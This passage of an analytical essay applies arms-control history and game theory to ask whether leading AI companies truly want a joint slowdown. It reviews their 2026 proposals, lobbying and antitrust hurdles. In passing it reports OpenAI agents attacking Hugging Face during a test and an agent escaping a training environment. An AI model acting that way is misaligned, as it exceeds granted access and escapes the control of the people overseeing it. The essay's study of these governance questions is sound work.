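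Majority support among researchers would not rule out one-sided deadlock either. Suppose that the leaders of five AI developers were drawn at random from a pool of potential leaders, 60 per cent of whom wanted a joint slowdown. The chance that all five wanted it would be about 8 per cent. With 90 per cent support, it would be 59 per cent. Real leaders read the same research and talk to each other, so they are more likely to agree than leaders drawn at random, but they could agree that nobody should slow down.

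## How arms control historians tell deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma

Surveys provide little evidence of what the heads of AI companies would accept. Cold War historians had the same difficulty judging what governments would accept, until officials released some of the secret papers behind their public offers. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used such papers to ask whether the United States wanted the disarmament treaty it was negotiating in 1955.

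### The Soviet offer of May 1955

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were negotiating in a United Nations subcommittee. In March 1955 the four Western members made proposals that the Soviet Union did not accept. On 10 May the Soviet delegation presented a plan adopting much of the Western position. It accepted the Western ceilings on armed forces of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also offered inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. By then, according to Evangelista, the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty.

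The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on disarmament in 1955. On 21 July President Eisenhower proposed instead that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected this "Open Skies" plan two weeks later, as McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary*. In September the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on the positions his government had taken before the summer, so the United States no longer stood by terms the Soviet Union had largely accepted.

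In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would have wanted the treaty, but fear of cheating would have kept them from it. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, and that the game was therefore deadlock. Those documents are evidence only of American motives. For Soviet motives, Evangelista drew on speeches, memoirs and the tape-recorded recollections of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which are weaker evidence than minutes written at the time. If the Soviet leaders did want the treaty, the deadlock was one-sided.

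Evangelista used the case to test two strategies for cooperation. In tit-for-tat, one side cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. In GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side makes a series of small concessions and invites the other to match them. Both strategies are meant for rivals who would gain from mutual restraint. If the United States preferred to keep arming, a Soviet concession could narrow the differences between the two sides' texts without making a treaty more likely.

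### What American officials said in private

American military leaders had opposed an agreement well before the Soviet offer. In May 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) told Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with the Soviet Union that did not seriously harm American security.

The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* records a meeting at which Wilson, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, and other officials reviewed disarmament policy. Robert Bowie of the State Department said the Defense Department had argued in its paper that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Dulles doubted that the United States could work out a plan with a powerful country it did not trust, but thought it had to keep trying. Otherwise, he said, the world would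 conclude that the Americans wanted to keep their nuclear superiority or even start a war. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan and pointed out that the Soviet Union would take the blame if it refused.

These remarks show that a government can have reasons to make offers whether or not it wants them accepted. But other remarks at the meeting are evidence against the simplest version of deadlock. One official asked whether the group supported the Defense paper's idea that the plan should be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson rejected the idea and asked for a fair plan that both countries could accept. Dulles said he assumed that everyone sincerely wanted an effective plan, and the others agreed. Major General Herbert Loper, who had presented the paper, explained that the military services thought disarmament would harm American interests unless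 Soviet intentions changed fundamentally, but that this did not justify an insincere proposal.

It is also hard to tell whether the Defense Department disliked disarmament itself or only expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Suppose an official has prisoner's dilemma preferences, scoring arming alone at 3, mutual disarmament at 2, mutual arming at 1 and disarming alone at 0. If the official expects the other side to cheat undetected with probability *r*, signing and complying is worth 2(1 − *r*), which is less than the 1 from mutual arming whenever *r* is above 50 per cent. If the official instead scores disarming alone at −10, because being deceived would be a disaster, a probability of cheating above about 8 per cent is enough. Such an official would oppose the treaty in private as firmly as one in deadlock, but better inspection could change only the first official's mind.

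Robert Anderson, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave arguments of both kinds. He feared that the United States would keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union, which is a worry about cheating. But he also said that American industry could now expand arms production rapidly and would lose this ability under an agreement, whereas a totalitarian state could rearm more easily. This would put the United States at a disadvantage even if both sides kept their word, so it is better evidence of deadlock.

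The evidence from the following summer is mixed too. Wilson sent Eisenhower a memorandum on 28 June. Evangelista drew on passages from it that officials refused to declassify in 1982 and released in 1989. Eisenhower learned what the memorandum said on 29 June, according to a handwritten note reproduced in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*. Yet on 30 June the National Security Council, which advises the president, adopted the policy that the United States should "actively seek" a system to regulate and reduce armaments, as *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* later noted. Either the Council overruled the Defense Department, or it adopted a goal its members did not expect to reach. A government that wanted no treaty could still adopt such a policy if it also insisted on controls nobody knew how to build. Strauss and Loper had both said in January that inspectors could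 never be sure all nuclear weapons were gone.

Evangelista also used the case to criticise theories that treat a country as one person. Tit-for-tat leaves out domestic pressure for arms, and GRIT overstates the role of leaders' mistaken beliefs about each other. In January 1955 the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission held different positions. Dulles recalled that Eisenhower would not insist on cuts in conventional forces if nuclear weapons could be abolished, because American industrial power would then be a strong deterrent. Wilson wondered whether the president still thought so now that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear weapon. If each department could block a treaty, the government could act as if it had deadlock preferences even when the president did not.

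### Each side misjudging the other

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) proposed almost the opposite explanation of the nuclear arms race. He called it a "perceptual dilemma", in which each superpower most wants mutual disarmament but believes that the other most wants to be the only one armed. Plous based this on a survey of the United States Senate and of people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and on a review of American and Soviet political declarations.

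The scores below illustrate how country A might see the situation. Country B sees it the same way with the names reversed.

| Outcome | A's own score | The score A thinks B gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| A arms alone | 2 | 0 |
| B arms alone | 0 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |

A believes that B will arm whatever A does, so A arms to avoid getting 0. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, although both would have got 3 by disarming. If A thought that B was in deadlock, the 2 and the 1 in the last column would change places and A would still arm. A country may therefore be sincere but wrong when it reports that its rival prefers a race, and its rival may be making the same mistake. Each side here is sure of what the other wants and would probably dismiss friendly words as propaganda, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model a small suspicion is enough to start a race but talking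 can sometimes remove the suspicion.

One weakness of Plous's evidence is that politicians answering a survey have good reason to say they prefer "mutual disarmament", which commits them to no particular terms. The American officials in Evangelista's documents could have given the same answer in 1955 while opposing every treaty on offer. The stand-ins on the Soviet side did not decide Soviet policy. Other observers also saw the rivalry differently. In a later survey, Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners more often described it as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma.

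Both accounts may be right, since Evangelista studied particular talks in the 1950s and Plous surveyed politicians about three decades later. They also imply different responses to a concession. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), Plous ran an experiment comparing a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. Matching alone kept people competing in both a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. The cooperative opening produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma, where it could correct a false belief.

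The experiment had no deadlock condition, but the theory clearly predicts that a player who prefers mutual racing would accept the concession and keep racing. A lack of response would be weaker evidence, because trust can be too low for one gesture to change it. In other laboratory experiments, well-meaning players cooperated less often than a standard model of reassurance predicts, and their success depended heavily on their initial trust in each other.

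### Different preferences, and where they come from

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) treated arms races as the product of several patterns of preference, so neither deadlock nor misperception has to explain every one. They worked out the ranking for one state at a time and then combined the rankings into games. Each state can have the ranking from the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or deadlock, so two states can form six pairings, three of which include at least one state in deadlock. They left out chicken because they thought it too unstable to describe a continuing arms race.

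Downs and colleagues compared three ways to slow a race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly through actions, and negotiating. The most promising way depends on how the rival ranks the possible outcomes. A first step taken alone could reassure a rival in a stag hunt, but a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit it unless further steps depended on a response. None of the three gives a state in deadlock a reason to stop racing, unless the approach also changes what that state wants or gets in return.

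A state trying to tell deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma can easily misread its rival. Downs and colleagues list as causes deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, the difficulty of interpreting the other side's actions, and imperfect control over one's own side. They also show why a faster build-up need not mean that a state wants to race more. Suppose one country builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival now needs more weapons, and so more money, to achieve the same military effect. It buys about 5 per cent more weapons if its demand for that effect responds weakly to cost (an elasticity of −0.5), and about 5 per cent fewer if its demand responds strongly (−1.5).

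Downs and colleagues took their examples from arms races that did not end in war. They reproduce a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, from Britain and France in 1840–66 to the United States and the Soviet Union after 1946. The list includes the race between Britain and Germany, which Huntington dates to 1898–1912, two years before they went to war. Examples chosen this way can show that different preferences produce arms races, but not how common deadlock is.

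In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis (1988) made a broader objection that covers this gap. He argued that researchers studying cooperation between states took the states' preferences as given, without asking how often states are in a prisoner's dilemma or how their preferences form and change. The objection applies as much to Oye's advice to suspect deadlock first as to the habit of assuming a prisoner's dilemma. Because preferences change, even a correct diagnosis can become outdated. Jervis cites research on how American attitudes to anti-satellite weapons changed as satellites acquired offensive as well as defensive military uses.

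Jervis also doubted that "cooperation" and "defection" are clear categories. In 1986 a newspaper reported that an Air Force delay had kept the United States within the limits of a 1979 arms treaty. When the United States exceeded those limits later that year, some critics thought one motive was to show that a scandal over arms sales to Iran had not weakened the administration. A government can therefore keep to a limit without wanting to, or break one for reasons that have little to do with its rival.

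### Private records, accepted offers and inspection

Private records are the most direct evidence of what a government wants, although officials also write them to persuade colleagues. The important passages are those where officials discuss an agreement that everyone would keep. If they still object to it, they are in deadlock over that agreement, but if their objections all concern cheating, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma. The most revealing passages may be the last to become public. Wilson's memorandum took 34 years to come out in full, too late to help anyone negotiating at the time.

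A rival's acceptance of an offer gives quicker evidence. A government that wants a limit should be pleased when its rival accepts its terms, while one that made the offer for show has to find a way to withdraw it. The American reservation of September 1955 looks like such a withdrawal, though a government can have honest reasons to reconsider old proposals, such as new weapons or doubts about inspection. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if a government retreated several times, each time after its rival had conceded its latest condition. McDonnell warns that the chance to blame an opponent publicly for a failure has often tempted governments enough to derail early attempts at cooperation.

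The later halt in nuclear testing fits a prisoner's dilemma better than deadlock. In June 1955 Eisenhower approved the conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive, safeguarded disarmament agreement. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. As McDonnell describes, the moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The rush to test beforehand fits countries that wanted an advantage but would accept a shared limit. The American change of position between 1955 and 1958 also suggests that deadlock over one measure can end, even between the same rivals.

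A government that wants an arms limit needs some way to know that its rival is keeping it, so willingness to accept inspection can distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. But inspection can also reveal military secrets. Khrushchev's government offered ground inspection posts but refused American flights over its territory when, as Evangelista notes, the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States and its allies. Aerial photographs could have exposed Soviet weakness and helped the Americans choose targets, so the government could have refused the flights and still wanted a treaty. Evangelista notes that the US Navy, too, resisted inspections intrusive enough to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones.

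A government can avoid a treaty as effectively by demanding too much inspection as by refusing it. Loper said in January 1955 that effective controls would require a radical change in how Soviet leaders saw the rest of the world, and that after such a change a disarmament agreement would come almost as a matter of course. On those terms, the United States could call for disarmament indefinitely without having to accept any. McDonnell advises negotiators to make inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it can be used to gather intelligence. A government that rejects even this limited inspection, and proposes no alternative, gives much stronger evidence of deadlock than one that only refuses to open everything. The same distinction would matter for AI companies because they have trade secrets to protect from their rivals.

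## What developers say and do about binding limits

Historians can test a government's sincerity against its private records, but AI companies publish few such records, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by their public conduct. In the 2025 exchange with Shulman, Barnett suggested that if developers would prefer mutual restraint and race only because they cannot hold back alone, they can be expected to support measures that slow everyone down, while going as fast as they can in the meantime. Barnett knew of no AI company lobbying for slower progress internationally, and took this as a sign that the companies may not want it.

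A developer in deadlock would also go as fast as it could, so the test depends on the lobbying. Not lobbying for a binding limit is only weak evidence of deadlock, because a limit helps even developers who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose two developers would each gain 2.6 from mutual restraint, as they would in the earlier example if both put the risk at 7 per cent. A lobbying campaign would cost 0.2 and raise the chance of a binding limit by five percentage points. That increase is worth 0.13 to each developer, so neither would pay for the campaign alone, even though their combined gain of 0.26 exceeds its cost. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore lobby less than they would all like. Spending money to defeat a limit is much better evidence of deadlock than not lobbying for one.

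### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic moved first, in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to Felstead (2026), the essay argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and it discussed systems that could verify what other companies were doing. That comes close to a conditional offer, although a company can want the option of pausing without wanting to use it yet.

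On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards, and wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Yet OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki stressed that this did not mean greatly accelerating the research was the right collective choice.

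That is almost exactly the combination Barnett's test checks for. But Pachocki also gave reasons for speed that have little to do with wanting to win. One is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect people from other AI systems. Another is that advances in safety have mostly come from advances in AI generally. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reason in writing. This second reason would still hold if every company slowed down together, and somebody who gave it enough weight could be in deadlock.

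Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, Anthropic would immediately and unilaterally give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of access as employees. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together. The first step makes promises easier to check but does not itself slow Anthropic down.

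Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Shulman had predicted that most leaders would welcome a delay of that length. Amodei also had reasons to refuse a permanent ban. AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. These preferences roughly match those of the main developer in the earlier example, which wanted a delay of one or two years but not three.

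Amodei had not always thought this. In an earlier essay, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. This objection is about enforcement, so it is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma. But he dismissed calls for a pause in 2023 for a different reason. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach safety researchers much, so a delay would have achieved little. Somebody who believes that is in deadlock over a delay, even if rivals can be trusted.

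Amodei changed his mind because, in 2026, AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. So Barnett's account of what Anthropic wanted could have been right in 2025 but out of date by September 2026.

Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The agreement had so far required little of the companies, since nobody had yet specified a binding pace.

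### A limit without a number

On 22 November Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is about as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing at random among five options, so a lower score means better prediction. Under his proposal, no lab would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports that Pachocki also warned of rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

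Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

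A developer in deadlock could honestly make that last statement, even though it sounds like a strong preference for restraint. In the earlier example, the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist all score catastrophe at −90 and never building at 0, so all three would give up superintelligence if building it were certain to cause catastrophe. They differ over how likely catastrophe is, and Altman and Brockman did not say how high the risk would have to be for them to stop.

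They did not name a first limit either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they also left open who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. All the companies could accept a first limit that none of them expected to reach for years without slowing down, but a limit just above the best current model could stop them within months. OpenAI could be in a prisoner's dilemma over one limit and in deadlock over the other.

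A pause that OpenAI reports making is better evidence. The company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost". In both a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, holding back alone is a developer's worst outcome, so if the pause was real, it suggests that OpenAI puts some weight on safety even when its rivals keep going. But the escape gave OpenAI unusual reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, so a short pause afterward doesn't show what the company would do under ordinary conditions.

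Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". But he objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could keep to a limit on perplexity while making its models more capable in the second stage.

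In Fearon's terms, the companies were now bargaining over which deal to make and had not yet reached the problem of enforcing it. A developer that wanted no deal could prolong this argument indefinitely, as a government can by demanding impossible inspections. Kaplan offered a proposal along with the objections, which counts somewhat against the suspicion of stalling.

The choice of measure also determines who has to slow down. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. A limit on training computation at that level would not have applied to most of them, although some were among the most capable in the world.

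Meanwhile, both companies kept building models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 describes the last as a marked improvement on the company's best released model. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would keep such information secret whether it wanted a slower race or only wanted to protect its lead.

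### Leaders' estimates, and people who reject restraint

Axios reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is above 10 per cent. Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In 2025 Shulman named Amodei and Musk as leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

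Shulman also thought that neither of them would want a permanent ban. In the model from the philosophy teacher's essay, that preference limits how low they can score catastrophe. If winning is worth 10 and losing −2, an evenly matched race that ends safely is worth 4 on average. Somebody who sees a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and still prefers that race to never building must score catastrophe above −36, the point at which the expected loss (0.1 × 36) equals the expected gain (0.9 × 4). The −90 used in the earlier examples would be too low for such a person. A leader can therefore sincerely report a frightening risk estimate and still be in deadlock over a ban, if the benefits seem large enough.

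Others dismiss a pause without giving any estimate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled one out because China would not join, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this means that losing would be about as bad as anything could be, which in the essay's model rules out deadlock between evenly matched rivals. His remark is therefore a better argument for an enforceable agreement with China than for racing, unless he is confident that the United States will win. Barnett had suggested that governments might instead restrict AI too much, since politicians can win credit for restrictions whose burdens fall on the whole world, but Bessent apparently did not expect much credit for a pause.

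Shulman thinks most heads of the largest cloud companies see AI purely as a business and do not believe in AGI. Such executives may be in deadlock over any rule that delays products they can sell next year, but they might hardly resist a limit on superintelligence, because they would not expect it to affect them.

Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and can profit from a race whoever wins, has lobbied against American export controls. Even at Anthropic, Jack Clark, who has led its policy work, has said that the greatest risk is America failing to use AI. This need not contradict Amodei's plan, since a country can use AI widely while its companies delay the next generation, but it shows how much emphasis can vary within a company.

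### Why the leaders do not simply agree to stop

Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey, has asked why leaders who voice such fears don't just agree to stop. Grace names Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asks whether the four, if they decided to pause together, could really not persuade the other people they needed or work out how to police the agreement. Grace also asks what prevents a deal with China's leader, and whether the four have nothing he wants.

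The deadlock objection offers a simple explanation, that developers do not want to stop, but there are others. One reply to Grace is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have "borrowed" power, which they may keep only while their companies make progress. Musk owns more of his companies but still needs investors who expect growth. A chief executive could therefore want a pause while the company acted as if it were in deadlock, just as American departments in 1955 could block a treaty that the president might have accepted. Another reply is that each leader overestimates the chance of winning. A more cynical reply is that talk of danger attracts investors, who take it as a sign of power.

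Competition law is another obstacle because an agreement between rivals to slow down can count as an illegal restriction on what they offer customers. Felstead warned in June that this might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had raised. In September Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. According to Constantin, the European Commission could not easily help because it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and nobody had asked it to help.

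Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Later statements are therefore more informative, because a leader who calls for a slowdown now risks giving the plaintiffs more evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic executives kept calling for a slowdown in November and December. They also described limits that each lab could adopt individually, perhaps partly as a precaution against such lawsuits.

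*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies could misuse private talks, for example to keep prices high. But a developer in deadlock doesn't need permission to discuss a slowdown, so the request is still some evidence that Amodei wants a slowdown. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic also accepted conditions that made the talks useless for anything else, such as having regulators in the room. Antitrust law does little to explain an absence of lobbying, since American companies are generally free to ask a legislature for a law that would bind them all.

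Karpf (2026) raises a different doubt in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In his plan, Amodei promises more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and its rival 30 per cent, with the usual scores of 10 for winning, −2 for losing and −90 for catastrophe. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 7 per cent at full speed and 3 per cent in a slower race that leaves their chances of winning unchanged.

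| | Full-speed race | Slower race | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | −0.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Rival** | −4.8 | −1.1 | 0 |

Both companies prefer the slower race to the full-speed one, so the leader's call for it is sincere and benefits its rival too. But the leader likes the slower race best, while the rival would most like nobody to build superintelligence. Self-interest could explain why a leading company asks for pacing instead of a halt, but that doesn't show that its fear of a race is false. Anthropic would provide much stronger evidence by accepting a limit that let its rivals catch up.

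### State laws and federal preemption

The companies' record on legislation predates these proposals. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires less, mainly transparency. Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption |
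|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Neutral on the final version | Supported | Opposed in 2025, proposed a narrow form in 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| **Google** | Opposed unless amended | Unclear | Supported, with light federal rules |
| **Meta** | Registered concerns | Mild praise once the legislature had passed it | Supported |
| **Elon Musk (xAI)** | Supported | Unclear | Unclear |

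Trade groups representing Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also opposed New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety law, and Clark criticised it. Anthropic told California's governor that the benefits of the final SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this.

None of these laws limits how fast developers can advance AI. The laws in California and New York require developers to test their models and publish the results and their safety plans, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A developer could therefore oppose such a law as useless paperwork and still want a joint delay. A developer could also support the law because it was already doing everything the law requires.

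A company may also oppose a law because it would bind only some of its rivals. A state can regulate companies that do business there but has little power over a Chinese lab that does not. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would reject such a rule as firmly as a developer in deadlock would, just as the moderate in the earlier example would not stop while the optimist kept racing.

Several objections from the same company are stronger evidence of deadlock than one, provided they are at least partly independent. Suppose a developer that wants mutual restraint opposes 40 per cent of safety bills because of how they are drafted or whom they bind, while one in deadlock opposes 80 per cent. Seeing a company oppose one bill would raise the probability that it is in deadlock from 50 to 67 per cent, and seeing it oppose four for independent reasons would raise it to 94 per cent. But a company's objections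 are seldom independent. If it opposed all four bills because it wanted a single national law, the four objections together would be little more evidence of deadlock than the first alone.

Third-party audits provide a fairer comparison, because OpenAI says it wants them. Pachocki proposed outside auditors to enforce safety standards, and Altman promised to let evaluators in. But according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator and industry critic quoted by Axios, OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring such audits in Massachusetts and other states. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma should prefer a mandatory audit to a voluntary one, because it binds rivals too. A voluntary audit is more attractive to a company that wants to control the terms or stop when it likes.

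OpenAI may have had sound objections to how these bills were written. It also opposed them before Altman made his promise in September, so it could have changed its mind since. If it has, it should now support a well-drafted audit bill.

Several of the same companies behaved similarly in Europe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers the most capable models. All except Meta later signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, as did Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that its objections to the rest of the code had little to do with catastrophic risk.

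Support for preemption is harder to interpret than opposition to a single bill, because a company that wanted strict limits on everyone might well prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. The interpretation depends on what would replace the state laws. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws before Congress had passed any national safety law. The moratorium would have removed limits without replacing them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed "surgical" preemption, covering only the safety functions of a federal law that would require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

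The power to block a model is a much more serious limit than a duty to publish, because it could stop a company from releasing its most valuable product. It could also hurt smaller rivals more. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* charges that Amodei's proposals would burden competitors, particularly those whose models anyone can download. It quotes a French technologist who summarized Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

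In the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep others out. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. Most worried about the opposite, because they thought industry influence was more likely to produce weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, because companies had made them in ways that seemed self-serving.

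If companies usually push for weaker rules, a company's request for a strong rule is better evidence that it wants the limit. The evidence would be weaker if the rule mainly restricted its rivals. But there were only 17 interviews, none with anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they took place more than two years before Amodei's proposal, so they cannot show whether Anthropic's motives are an exception.

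### Campaign money and the White House accord

Political spending is better evidence than a public statement because it costs the donor money. In August and September 2025, backers of three new political funds announced plans to spend heavily in favour of AI innovation. One of them, Leading the Future, reportedly had more than $100 million, and the people involved included Brockman and Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into each of the other two.

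About fourteen months later, Brockman signed the proposal for shared limits on superintelligence. Someone can consistently oppose state rules on today's products and want a limit on far more capable systems. Brockman may also have become more worried during 2026, as Amodei did. But large donations to candidates who oppose regulation make any binding limit less likely, including the kind Brockman now says he wants. Leading the Future is therefore the strongest evidence against taking OpenAI's proposal at face value, although it reflects on its funders and not on everyone at the company. *Transformer*, an AI policy publication, judged that the industry's political groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections, while groups favouring safety rules did well.

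The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. President Trump and the companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

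Observers can easily use these deadlines to check whether the companies keep their promises, but can learn little from them about deadlock. An auditor doesn't necessarily slow a company down, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators more access than an ordinary auditor would have. For them, signing may be closer to Oye's harmony than to cooperation. Meta's signature is better evidence about deadlock, because Meta had refused to sign the European code. Even so, a company might sign a voluntary accord because it hopes to avoid a law.

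### Where each developer stands

The record supports different conclusions about different degrees of restraint:

| | Safety rules that cost little speed | A joint slowdown of a year or two | A permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Supports most | Says it wants one | Opposes |
| **OpenAI** | Accepts voluntary rules, has opposed several laws | Says it wants shared limits but names no length | Opposes, unless people would lose control |
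| **xAI** | Musk supported SB 1047 | Musk endorsed Amodei's call | Probably opposes |
| **Google** | Accepts voluntary rules, has opposed or tried to weaken some laws | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Meta** | Has resisted most | Unclear | Unclear |

The case for a prisoner's dilemma over a short slowdown is strongest for Anthropic. Its leaders have asked for a slowdown, said how long it should last, and proposed a law that could block their own models. The main reason for doubt is that the slowdown they describe would let Anthropic keep its lead.

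OpenAI's case is less clear because its senior people have taken different positions. Judging by Pachocki's essay alone, the company is probably in a prisoner's dilemma, but its record on state laws, taken alone, suggests deadlock. The September pause supports the first reading, but the company has not yet backed a specific binding limit that would slow it down.

Musk has spoken in favor of restraint more consistently than most rivals, and he backed SB 1047 when Google and OpenAI opposed it. Backing the bill was a stronger commitment than his three-word post in September, but he may also have backed it because it would have burdened companies that were then ahead of xAI.

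For Google, the legislative record suggests deadlock over state regulation, but it provides little evidence of how the company would view a slowdown that bound every leading company. Hassabis is one of the four leaders Grace describes as warning of a huge risk, but it is not clear how far that concern influences Google's lobbying.

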